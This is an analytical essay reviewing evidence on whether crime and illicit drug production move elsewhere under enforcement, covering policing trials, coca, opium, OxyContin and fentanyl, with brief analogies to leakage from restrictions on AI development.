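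With the corrections, extra patrols reduced reported crime on the treated streets by about 13 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Patrols and services together prevented an estimated 101 crimes, but nearby streets had an estimated 914 additional crimes. The net effect was a rise of 813, or about 2 percent of the city's reported crime. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 914 to a rise of 1,926, so the programme may have reduced crime, increased it or had no effect, but a large reduction is very unlikely. In the published version, Blattman and colleagues rule out a fall of more than 2 percent in total crime.

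Taken literally, the central estimates mean that nine crimes appeared nearby for every crime prevented, a quotient of about −9. Imprecision is a more likely explanation than simple displacement, which can't account for that ratio because a thief who moves to the next street has no reason to steal nine times as often. The estimate for patrols is an average rise of 0.017 crimes per nearby street, multiplied by about 52,000 streets, so an error of 0.01 in the average would change the total by more than 500 crimes. The quotient is also unstable because the gain in the target area was close to zero.

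Property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences across the city, while violent crime fell by 177, including a fall of 60 in homicides and sexual assaults. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but the difference between property and violent crime is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.07). Blattman and colleagues explain the difference by how long motives last. A thief deterred by a patrol still wants money and can steal elsewhere, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen later. The mayor's office estimated that 81 percent of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. The researchers also cite an experiment with drink-driving checkpoints in India, where drunk drivers took other routes.

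### How often displacement appears

Reviews of many studies are more favourable to the police than the results from Bogotá, which is only one city. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Of the 574 observations that could have revealed displacement or diffusion of benefits, 26 percent showed displacement and 27 percent showed diffusion. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare displacement with the original reduction in crime. When crime moved to other places in these studies, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction.

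The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, advises treating these percentages as a general guide and explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The 574 observations are also not independent tests, since they averaged more than five per evaluation. The percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how large it was, and one large relocation could cancel the gains from several successful projects.

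Braga and colleagues found 65 studies of hot spots policing with 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average reduction was small, and smaller still in the 27 randomised studies. Only 46 of the 78 tests measured displacement or diffusion, and their overall result was a diffusion of benefits. An earlier meta-analysis by Braga and others, from 2014, put the average improvement in surrounding areas at about 0.10 standard deviations, which is also small.

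Some randomised trials have found a net reduction in crime after allowing for displacement. In Philadelphia, police put foot patrols in 60 violent hot spots for 12 weeks and left 60 similar ones as controls. *A location discrete choice model of crime* cites the result as 53 violent crimes prevented, net of displacement.

Criminologists in this field mostly consider the effects of hot spots policing settled. Braga and Weisburd (2020) see little disagreement that it has a significant impact on crime, and they quote a 2018 report that such programmes tend to reduce crime in nearby areas too, an effect called diffusion of benefits. The field is small, and Weisburd both ran the two Jersey City studies and co-edited that report. Blattman and colleagues disagree about diffusion, because they think the direction of spillovers is uncertain and may be harmful on average.

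Their main objection is that the earlier estimates look too precise. Of 13 spillover estimates in the 2014 meta-analysis, eight had p-values below 0.001, although the median study had fewer than 30 treated places. The Bogotá experiment had hundreds, yet its estimates were nowhere near as precise. Many of the smaller studies probably understated their uncertainty, in which case the averages based on them are less certain too. This is a good reason to doubt that diffusion is the usual result, but it doesn't establish that displacement is, and the 2014 average falls just inside the Bogotá experiment's 90 percent confidence interval.

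A six-month trial in Medellín, Colombia, was also inconclusive. Police added 50 to 70 minutes of patrols a day at 384 hot spots. The direct effects on crime were small, and there was no overall evidence that crime fell in surrounding areas, although car thefts fell both on the targeted streets and nearby.

### Why an experiment can miss displacement

A study that finds no significant displacement may be too small to detect it, because displaced crime spreads out. Suppose police prevent 40 offences at a hot spot and all 40 move into a surrounding area that normally has 1,000. Offences there rise by 4 percent. If offences occur independently, the difference between two counts of that size typically varies by about 45 through chance alone, so a researcher could easily miss even complete displacement.

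Researchers also tend to look for displaced crime only nearby, usually within one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres. Even the Bogotá analysis could not detect crime that moved more than 500 metres. If a thief moves from a treated street to a distant control street, crime rises in the comparison group and the policing looks more effective than it was.

Studies of larger areas reduce this problem but lack random assignment. A meta-analysis of 20 quasi-experiments in medium-sized and large areas, also cited in *A location discrete choice model of crime*, found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Over even greater distances, *Diffusion of crime control benefits* (Dávalos and Morales, 2022) found no balloon effect between Colombian municipalities after coca eradication.

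The programmes were mostly short. Philadelphia's foot patrols lasted 12 weeks, a trial in Jacksonville, Florida, lasted 90 days, and Bogotá's programme, which was longer than many, lasted eight months. Offenders who needed a year to find a new location would not appear in the results. For some tactics, there is hardly any evidence on displacement. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found that stopping pedestrians reduced crime by 13 percent in treated areas, but only four of its studies measured whether crime moved elsewhere.

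Many of these offenders also had good reasons to stay where they were. Braga and colleagues describe a typical drug corner, with poor lighting, an abandoned building where dealers can hide their stock, and a busy road that brings customers. A dealer who moves has to find another place with these features.

These experiments involved many local offenders, whereas frontier AI has only a few, well-funded developers. Average displacement can stay low when there are thousands of offenders, even if some move, but a single AI company's relocation could raise the leakage rate from almost nothing to a large fraction. That company could also afford to move much further than two blocks. However, researchers can track a few large companies individually, which was not possible with thieves in Bogotá.

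## Studies of where drug production moves under pressure

The policing experiments could detect crime that moved a few hundred metres. Drug crops can move across a country or a continent, and researchers can't randomly assign governments to suppress them, so they compare places and years with more or less government pressure. Their estimates of this displacement, known as the balloon effect, range from none to complete replacement of the lost crop.

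### Spraying coca in Colombia

Until 2015, Colombian aircraft sprayed herbicide on fields of coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Dávalos and Morales (2019), in *Is there a balloon effect?*, compared 1,116 adjoining municipalities between 2001 and 2010, using police records of spraying and satellite surveys by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They tested whether spraying reduced new coca in the same municipality a year later and whether it changed new coca in neighbouring ones.

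An ordinary comparison can't separate the two. If planes spray two adjacent municipalities and coca falls in both, each decline could come from the spraying at home, the spraying next door, or both. A spatial model estimates these influences together. In simplified form, the model is:

new coca = β × own spraying + θ × neighbours' spraying + λ × neighbours' new coca + municipality effect + year effect

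New coca is the change in a municipality's coca area from one year-end to the next. The municipality effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a place, such as its climate, and the year effect absorbs whatever changes everywhere at once, such as the world price of cocaine. The λ term accounts for clustering in coca growth. To find the spillover, the researchers add one sprayed hectare to a single municipality in the model and trace the effects through all these terms. The change in that municipality is the direct effect, and the sum of the changes elsewhere is the spillover.

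In the 2019 paper, each extra hectare of spraying reduced new coca by 0.08 hectares in the sprayed municipality and by 0.03 hectares in neighbouring municipalities. Preventing one hectare of new coca in the sprayed municipality therefore took about twelve hectares of spraying. Dávalos and Morales call the reductions 8 percent and 3 percent, but these are percentages of a hectare, not of a municipality's coca. The reduction in neighbouring municipalities is a diffusion of benefits, which they attribute to growers' fear of being sprayed next when they learn of spraying nearby.

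The paper's total effect of −0.12 seems hard to reconcile with its coefficients. The coefficient for neighbours' spraying, θ, is +0.03, which on its own would mean displacement. The spillover can still be negative because λ is 0.30, so less new coca in one place goes with less next door. But if the model averages over each municipality's neighbours, as such models usually do, an extra hectare of spraying everywhere changes new coca by (−0.08 + 0.03) / (1 − 0.30), or about −0.07 hectares. That is no larger than the direct effect, so the spillover would be near zero or slightly positive. Without θ, the formula gives a result close to the paper's total.

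The later version of the study, which runs to 2015, is more convincing on this point. Dávalos and Morales find a reduction of 0.09 hectares locally and 0.07 in neighbouring areas. They also tried a model without the λ term, in which the spillover is θ, and got very similar results. The version in *Spatial Economic Analysis* uses that kind of model and again finds that benefits spread to neighbours.

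Both versions contain an exception, but it changed when the 2022 paper added five years of data, so it is hard to rely on. Colombia first allowed spraying inside natural parks in 2005 and inside indigenous reserves in 2007. In the 2019 paper, allowing spraying in parks was associated with more new coca, mostly in neighbouring municipalities. In the 2022 paper, displacement appears only around indigenous reserves. Dávalos and Morales suggest that reserves often cross municipal borders, so a grower could move to a neighbouring municipality without leaving the reserve.

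The main result has two other weaknesses. Pilots sprayed where there was a lot of coca, and a municipality that has just had an unusually large crop may grow less the next year even without spraying. In the model, that drop could look like an effect of spraying. The study also looks for displacement mainly between neighbouring municipalities. Those with coca average about 2,000 square kilometres, so a farmer can move a long way within one without it counting as displacement. If production moved to the other side of the country, the year effect would absorb much of the change. In 2001 the clusters of coca were in the Amazon region, and by 2010 there were also clusters on the Pacific coast and in the north. This could reflect long-distance displacement or an expansion unrelated to spraying.

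Several earlier studies of Colombia did find displacement. Rincón-Ruiz and Kallis (2013) found that spraying in one municipality was associated with more coca in neighbouring ones the following year. Dávalos and Morales object that the statistic behind this result measures association and can't separate direct effects from spillovers. Dion and Russler (2008) described coca spreading into remote areas that had none before 2005. Moreno-Sánchez, Kraybill and Thompson (2003) found that the national coca area grew as eradication intensified. This last result is weak evidence for displacement, because the government may have eradicated more in response to the growth in coca.

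### Coca in three countries

Almost all the coca in these studies grows in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, and for two decades the crop rose in Colombia when it fell in the other two, and the reverse. Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, in *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)*, give these UNODC figures, in hectares:

| Year | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 40,100 | 171,600 |
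| 2000 | 163,300 | 58,000 |
| 2010 | 62,000 | 92,100 |

In the 1990s, coca cultivation fell by 113,600 hectares in Peru and Bolivia and rose by 123,200 in Colombia. If suppression in Peru and Bolivia caused the whole Colombian increase, the leakage rate (the increase elsewhere divided by the reduction) was slightly above 1. In the next decade, cultivation fell by about 101,000 hectares in Colombia under Plan Colombia, a programme of spraying and military pressure, and rose by 34,000 in Peru and Bolivia. If suppression in Colombia caused that whole increase, the leakage rate was about one third.

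Raffo López and colleagues tested the pattern in Colombia, Bolivia and Peru with three jointly estimated equations, one for each country. Each equation relates a country's coca area to the American street price of cocaine, eradication, a period of harsher policy, and the coca area in the other two countries. Colombia's coca area fell by 1.06 percent when the area in the other two countries rose by 1 percent. The corresponding falls were 0.84 percent in Bolivia and 1.33 percent in Peru. Raffo López and colleagues conclude that the net effect of repression in any one country tended to be zero.

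The estimates do not fully support that conclusion. An elasticity near −1 does not mean that one hectare replaced another, because a percentage is worth a different number of hectares in each country. In 1990, 1 percent of the coca in Peru and Bolivia was 1,716 hectares, and 1.06 percent of Colombia's was 425, so Colombia would have replaced only a quarter of any loss. In 2000, the same elasticity implies that Colombia would have replaced each hectare lost in Peru and Bolivia with three. The table's figure of about one third for the 2000s also contradicts the idea that repression had no net effect.

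Each equation also has only about 19 yearly observations, and relates one country's crop to another's without showing what caused the change. Dávalos and Morales similarly object that coca might increase in one country because that country eradicated less, rather than because its neighbour eradicated more.

Rouse and Arce (2006), in *The Drug-Laden balloon*, come closer to measuring pressure itself by estimating the effect of American military aid on coca cultivation in the central Andes, controlling for other influences. Their results support the balloon effect. But the United States sent more aid to countries where the drug trade worried it most, which makes cause and effect hard to separate here too.

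### Air interdiction and the move from Peru to Colombia

*Squeezing the balloon?* (Friesendorf, 2005) traces how so much coca ended up in Colombia. In the 1980s, Colombian traffickers bought coca paste, a half-finished form of cocaine, in Peru and Bolivia and flew it home in small planes to refine it. The United States helped Andean air forces find these planes by radar and force them down or shoot them down. The effort was sporadic until 1995, intensified sharply that year, and ended in 2001 after Peru's air force shot down a plane carrying an American missionary family.

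American planners expected farmers who had lost their buyers to give up coca. The price of coca leaves in Peru's main growing valley did collapse at first, from $3 a kilogram in January 1995 to $0.40 in September. By American estimates, Peru's coca area shrank from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,100 in 2000, but Colombia's grew from 50,900 to 136,200 over the same years.

Friesendorf believes that interdiction contributed to this move, and there is good evidence that it changed what traffickers did. A pilot's fee for one flight across the border rose from about $30,000 in 1994 to $180,000 in 1997. When Peru stopped shooting at planes for more than a month in late 1995, smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply. The fall in coca prices also points to interdiction, which would lower prices by keeping buyers away, whereas a smaller harvest should have raised them.

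However, much else was happening at the same time:

- A fungus appeared in Peru in 1991 and soon destroyed about 30 percent of the coca in the main valley.
- Colombian police arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel in 1995. The smaller groups that took over often had no planes and needed coca from nearby.
- Guerrillas and paramilitaries gained control of more Colombian territory, where farmers could grow coca out of the government's reach.
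- Colombia's coca area had already grown by more than a third between 1992 and 1995, before interdiction intensified.

This is why Friesendorf considers the balloon metaphor misleading. Squeezing a balloon is a single cause with an automatic effect, but the coca industry moved for several reasons, and people had to organise the move. Colombia's coca area also grew during a record spraying campaign, whereas the metaphor implies that production goes wherever there is less pressure. Friesendorf concludes that some of the move would probably have happened without interdiction, but more slowly and on a smaller scale. If so, the leakage rate from interdiction was below the value of about 1 suggested by the coca areas, though nobody knows by how much.

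The changes in the trade went beyond where coca was grown. As Colombian buyers left, Peruvians and Bolivians began to make more of the finished drug themselves. Cocaine rose from 9 percent of the coca products that police seized in Bolivia in 1994 to 61 percent in 1995. *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America* (Garzon Vergara, 2016) describes both the balloon effect and a "cockroach effect", in which the criminal groups themselves move. Garzon Vergara sees a turning point for cocaine trafficking between 2006 and 2008, when Colombia changed its interdiction tactics, Mexico stepped up its offensive against trafficking organisations, and the United States tightened control of its southwestern border. Because these three policies changed within two years, a researcher can see that the trade changed but not which policy changed it, as in the Peruvian case.

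### The Taliban's opium ban

The largest recent test began in April 2022, when the Taliban banned opium poppies in Afghanistan. Before the ban, the country produced about 80 percent of the world's illicit opium, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). The table shows UNODC's estimates of the area under poppy, taken from its *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) and later reporting, alongside the price of dried opium in Afghanistan.

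| Year | Area under poppy (hectares) | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | about $100 before the ban |
| 2023 | 10,800 | $408 in August |
| 2024 | 12,800 | about $730 in the first half |
| 2025 | 10,200 | $570 |
| 2026 | over 43,000 | about $500 |

Afghan opium production was about 6,200 tonnes before the ban, according to Amu TV (2026), which cites the UN's *World Drug Report*. By 2025 it had fallen to 296 tonnes, so farmers elsewhere would have had to grow about 5,900 extra tonnes to make up the difference.

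Other countries have grown much less opium than Afghanistan stopped producing after its ban. Myanmar became the largest producer in 2023 with just over 1,000 tonnes, but KabulNow (2026) reports UNODC's judgement that no country has made up for the Afghan collapse. Even if Myanmar's whole crop had been a response to the ban, it would have replaced only about 17 percent of the loss. The true share must be smaller, because Myanmar grew opium before the ban and its own troubles encouraged farmers to grow more. Its poppy area increased from 45,200 to 53,100 hectares in the latest survey, a ten-year peak that World Border Congress' *Myanmar’s opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak* links to years of conflict and economic instability.

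Production near Afghanistan is harder to measure. Authorities in India and Pakistan destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 in 2022. The increase could mean that farmers planted more, that officials searched harder, or both, and the figure leaves out undetected fields. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica 2026), written for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, contains more direct evidence of movement. The research team interviewed two Afghans who had left to grow poppy, one in Pakistan's Balochistan province and the other in Sistan Baluchistan in Iran. The two interviews show that farmers crossed the border, but not how many. UNODC had warned in 2024 that high prices and shrinking stocks might encourage cultivation in neighbouring countries.

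Opium keeps for years, and KabulNow reports that most of the opium and heroin seized in and around Afghanistan since the ban came from old stockpiles. Traffickers who could sell stored opium had less reason to look for new growers, so how little cultivation was replaced in the first three years probably understates what a longer ban would have caused. By 2026 these stocks were running out, according to Afghan Paper's Persian-language summary (2026) of the latest UNODC survey.

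High prices are also consistent with incomplete replacement. If other producers had filled the gap, the Afghan price should have fallen back towards $100. But some of the increase must be payment for the risk of growing a banned crop, as in the model of Becker and colleagues. In 2025 the price fell by 27 percent even though the harvest was smaller. UNODC thought this suggested a shift in the market, according to The Star's *Opium farming in Afghanistan shrank by a fifth in 2025* (2025). Buyers may have found opium elsewhere or wanted less of it.

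Some traffickers may have switched products instead of moving. Seizures of synthetic drugs, mostly methamphetamine, were about 50 percent more frequent in and around Afghanistan at the end of 2024 than in the third quarter of 2023. UNODC believes that synthetic drugs have become the new business model for organised crime groups there, because they are easy to make and hard to detect. The number of seizures depends on police effort as well as the size of the trade, so it can't show how much opium income methamphetamine replaced. Because methamphetamine is a stimulant, traffickers who switch to it aren't supplying heroin users with a substitute.

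In 2026 most of the new opium came from Afghanistan itself. Production there rose by about 1,200 tonnes in one year, roughly Myanmar's entire annual output. The increase was concentrated in the northeast, which had 59 percent of the country's poppy area in 2024 and 76 percent in 2026. Most poppy had traditionally grown in the southwest. Based on these shares, the northeast's poppy area grew from about 7,600 to 33,000 hectares in two years. In the southwestern province of Helmand, farmers hid more than 90 percent of their poppy fields, for example among wheat and barley.

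UNODC attributed the rise to deepening poverty, according to Associated Press' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation despite Taliban ban* (2026). Farmers told Bjelica's team about debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. An Afghan official, Qani, rejected UNODC's findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). Even on UNODC's figures, the 2026 poppy area was more than 80 percent below its level before the ban. The ban is weakening mainly because people subject to it have started to disobey it, which is a different problem from production moving to people it doesn't cover.

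### Why the estimates differ

Spraying could displace coca growing to other countries even if it doesn't displace it between Colombian municipalities. It may deter farmers in the next municipality while leading traffickers to buy more coca in Peru. Dávalos and Morales write in the 2019 paper that the balloon effect "is not responsible" for the failures of the war on drugs. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim because it doesn't cover Peru or Bolivia.

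How long producers have to adapt also matters, though it does not explain everything. In 1990 Colombia had about a fifth of Andean coca, the same share that producers outside Afghanistan had of illicit opium before the Taliban ban. Colombia quadrupled its crop over ten years, and Afghanistan's competitors have had only four. But the Colombian crop doubled between 1995 and 1998, offsetting about 80 percent of Peru's loss in those years. Three conditions absent in Myanmar and Pakistan helped Colombia expand: its own traffickers were the main buyers, they had already started planting at home, and they had no large stockpile to draw on.

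AI development would probably relocate more slowly than coca farming. A farmer can replant a coca plot within months, but a company that loses a large data centre cannot replace it that quickly. This delay is another reason leakage from a development restriction could start low and then grow.

Differences in measurement also cause disagreement. For 2000, the American estimate of Colombia's coca area is 136,200 hectares and UNODC's is 163,300, a difference larger than Bolivia's whole crop that year. Area is also an imperfect guide to production. Colombian and other Andean growers raised their yields between 1998 and 2001, and Afghan opium production grew fivefold in 2026 while the area grew about fourfold, partly because of better rainfall. A study that counts hectares can miss growers who respond to pressure by producing more on the land they have left.

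## Studies of what replaces a restricted drug

Drug users and producers can also respond to a restriction without moving, by switching to a different drug or ingredient. Some of the best evidence on substitution comes from the United States, which has seen sudden cuts in the supply of a painkiller, methamphetamine ingredients and possibly fentanyl ingredients. Researchers can use death certificates and hospital records to see what people took next.

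### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a slow-release pill containing oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Each pill held a dose meant to last twelve hours, but anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once, which made OxyContin one of the most widely abused opioids in the United States. In 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old version to pharmacies. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014.

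Over the same four years, heroin deaths more than tripled. This doesn't show that the new pill was responsible, because Florida was closing lax pain clinics and other states were changing their opioid policies at about the same time. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states to separate the pill's effect from these other changes. If the reformulation caused the rise, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. According to a national household survey, the share of people misusing OxyContin between 2004 and 2009 ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

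Their basic model for each state and year is:

heroin deaths = state effect + year effect + δ × misuse before 2010

The state and year effects work like the municipality and year effects in the Colombian coca model, so a national fall in heroin prices, for example, does not distort the comparison. The model estimates a separate δ for each year, which is the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people associated with each percentage point of earlier misuse, relative to 2009. Before the reformulation, δ was close to zero every year, so heroin deaths had been following about the same path in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards δ rose, and it was still rising in 2013, the last year of data.

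By then, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse in a state was associated with a 0.8-point fall in OxyContin misuse and about 2.5 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Rhode Island's earlier misuse rate had been 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, which implies about 2.2 more additional deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island. For comparison, the national heroin death rate in 2010 was about 1 per 100,000.

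Several checks support the result. Misuse of OxyContin predicted growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Cocaine deaths showed little of the same pattern, and leaving Florida out of the data hardly changed the estimate.

Alpert and colleagues also attribute as much as 80 percent of the national growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013 to the reformulation. This figure is less secure than the comparison between states because it relies on a prediction for a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists. They predict that heroin deaths there would have grown by 21 percent instead of the actual 101 percent. Other researchers point out that some people were switching to heroin before 2010, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the findings on what caused the switch as mixed. Alpert and colleagues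 acknowledge a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007 but reply that it can't explain such a sharp break in 2010.

Heroin was also an easy substitute. According to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, it was cheap, pure and widely available when pills became scarce.

### Whether deaths changed type or rose

In the first three years, deaths mainly shifted from one drug to another. Heroin deaths rose in the more exposed states, deaths from oxycodone and similar opioids probably fell, and Alpert and colleagues found no significant change in overdose deaths overall. A second working paper, summarised in Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018), concluded that one heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. In the terms used earlier, the leakage rate times the risk ratio was about 1.

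Alpert and colleagues conclude that the reformulation "simply shifted deaths from one drug to another", but their estimates of total deaths are too noisy to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Their death figures also can't separate the leakage rate from the risk ratio, because the same number of deaths could result from a few people switching to heroin and dying at a very high rate or from many switching and dying at a lower one. Treatment records suggest that many people switched. In 2012, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 51 extra heroin treatment admissions and 1.7 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly thirty admissions for every death. In a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of that third chose heroin. Only 3 percent reported giving up drugs.

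Over a longer period, total overdose deaths rose. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) again compared states by their earlier misuse and concluded that the reformulation had led illicit drug markets to grow and change. According to NBER's summary, *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, overall overdose rates rose in places where people had misused OxyContin. Between 2009 and 2017, the annual overdose death rate grew by 27 per 100,000 in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected. Powell and Pacula attribute this divergence to the reformulation.

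If the long-run estimate is right, the reformulation backfired. But that estimate is harder to defend than the three-year one because states had more time to diverge for other reasons, such as the uneven spread of fentanyl. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes that spread as localised and patchy until 2019, so some of the worst-affected states may simply have had fentanyl earlier.

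The reformulation is especially useful for studying substitution because no other company could legally make the old pill, so the response came from users rather than suppliers. Alpert and colleagues suggest that a reformulation like this might still do good eventually by deterring people who have not yet started. Powell and Pacula's results imply that, up to 2017, any such benefit was smaller than the harm.

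The distinction between existing and potential users also matters for AI. Withdrawing a model should cause more switching than never releasing it, because users of a withdrawn model have already built it into their work and still want what it did.

### Controls on methamphetamine ingredients

Users drove the switch from OxyContin to heroin, but when governments restrict the ingredients of an illegal drug, producers have to find a substitute.

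In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of ingredients for methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia's *The War on Drugs* (2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

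The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* reports that prices had almost returned to their old level within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months. The health benefits outlasted the price rise by more than a year, perhaps because some users were slow to return. Alpert and colleagues say such effects are short-lived because producers can switch from regulated ingredients to unregulated ones.

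A later round of controls had less effect on the market. During the 2000s, states began to restrict over-the-counter medicines used to make methamphetamine. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, could compare states that already had a law with those that did not. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent, but found no evidence of matching changes in the wider methamphetamine market.

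The most likely reason is that the closed laboratories were small and other suppliers could easily replace their output, especially Mexican traffickers, who were already the main suppliers. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* cites a US government intelligence assessment that the traffickers could easily get around Mexico's own import restrictions, and that methamphetamine in the United States had reached its highest purity and lowest price since 2005. The state laws would have looked like a considerable success if judged only by the number of laboratories.

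### Fentanyl after China's 2019 ban

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. From about 2015, it came to the United States directly from China, according to *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?*. In May 2019, China banned everyone except specially licensed firms from producing, selling or exporting any drug in the fentanyl class, so exporters could not get around the ban with a slightly different version.

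Direct shipments of fentanyl from China almost disappeared. *Shifting North American drug markets* reports that border seizures of these shipments fell from more than 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019. Some of this fall may have come before the ban, since the comparison starts two years earlier.

China's ban almost completely ended its exports of finished fentanyl, but the supply continued because traffickers in Mexico made the drug themselves from cheap ingredients sold by Chinese chemical companies. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, continued to rise and reached 76,000 in 2023.

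An earlier Chinese control had a similarly brief effect, if any. In 2017 China restricted carfentanil, a stronger relative of fentanyl. American overdose deaths dipped slightly in 2018 but were rising again by 2019, according to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*.

### The fentanyl shortage of 2023

In mid-2023, fentanyl deaths began to fall after rising more than 25-fold in 15 years. By the end of 2024, the annual death rate had fallen by more than a third. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026) that a major disruption of the illicit trade contributed to the decline.

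They had no direct measure of supply, so they combined several indirect ones, which Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, describes in detail:

- The average purity of the fentanyl powder that police seized fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024. Dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting a drug and keeping its price the same.
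- The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.
- Users of the social media site Reddit began to complain of a "drought" in July 2023. Moderators banned posts about shortages for a time, and complaints surged again when they lifted the ban.

*Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* reports that the word "drought" appeared in 0.13 percent of threads in Reddit's main fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023 (18 of 13,682), and in 3.6 percent over the next 16 months (143 of 3,993). People who post on Reddit are not typical fentanyl users, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is hard to see why they would suddenly start complaining of a shortage that didn't exist.

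Vangelov and colleagues looked at Canada to work out where the disruption began. Americans buy fentanyl made in Mexico, while Canadian traffickers mostly import ingredients and make the drug in Canada. A crackdown on Mexican cartels should therefore have left Canada largely unaffected. Yet Canadian opioid deaths started to decline in the third quarter of 2023, and they fell by 17 percent in 2024, according to the Manhattan Institute. Both supply chains depend on Chinese chemicals, so the researchers suspect that the disruption began in China.

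China tightened its controls on fentanyl ingredients after President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to cooperate more closely on drugs. Chinese authorities removed online advertisements for the chemicals, closed some marketplaces and warned companies against illegal sales. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported signs in 2025 that many Mexican cartels were struggling to get key ingredients and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling to foreigners.

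However, the November agreement can't have started a shortage that users were already describing in July. Earlier Chinese actions might have started it, or the agreement might have prolonged one that had another cause. Vangelov and colleagues say only that the shock was "possibly tied" to Chinese government actions, which is about as much as their evidence supports. Some coverage went further, including Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026).

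### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. The team, which includes Rosalie Pacula, a co-author of both OxyContin studies, repeated the analysis of powder purity with separate death rates for four US regions. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise when purity rises as well as fall when it falls.

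| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity more than halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. In some states they had peaked as early as 2021, well before any shortage.

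Dasgupta and colleagues also showed how easily unrelated trends can appear connected. In the original study, the correlation between purity and deaths was 0.37. Over the same period, the correlation between deaths and consumer price inflation was 0.63, although inflation cannot directly cause or prevent an overdose. When the researchers removed the shared trends, the correlation with inflation changed sign. The correlation between purity and deaths is therefore poor evidence of cause, although a weak link between them remained in the national data after the same correction.

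The purity figures may be misleading, because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA prioritized testing wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which are usually purer than what users buy. Part of the 2023 peak could reflect that change in sampling.

Unreliable purity figures would weaken both sides' arguments. Vangelov and colleagues would lose one of their main indicators, and the mismatch in the table would be weaker evidence about whether fentanyl became scarce. Evidence from other sources would then matter more. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* analysed urine samples from people entering a treatment programme in Chicago between 2023 and 2025. Fentanyl concentrations fell each year while morphine concentrations stayed stable. A fentanyl shortage would produce this pattern, but the data come from a single programme.

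The critics offer several other reasons for the fall in deaths:

- Fewer young people were starting to use opioids, and the existing users were ageing.
- Users had learned to take smaller amounts, and many had changed from injecting to smoking.
- Naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, had become easier to get, and so had treatment.
- Life was returning to normal after the pandemic. Road deaths, suicides and violent crime were falling too, as were overdose deaths from drugs other than opioids.

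Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who study long-term overdose trends, offer another explanation, which they call mortality displacement. According to the Cato Institute's summary, they argue that the pandemic hastened the deaths of the people at highest risk, so fewer of them remained to die in 2023 and 2024. They see the fall in deaths as a return to the long-term trend after an unusual surge, although a supply shock may have contributed to it.

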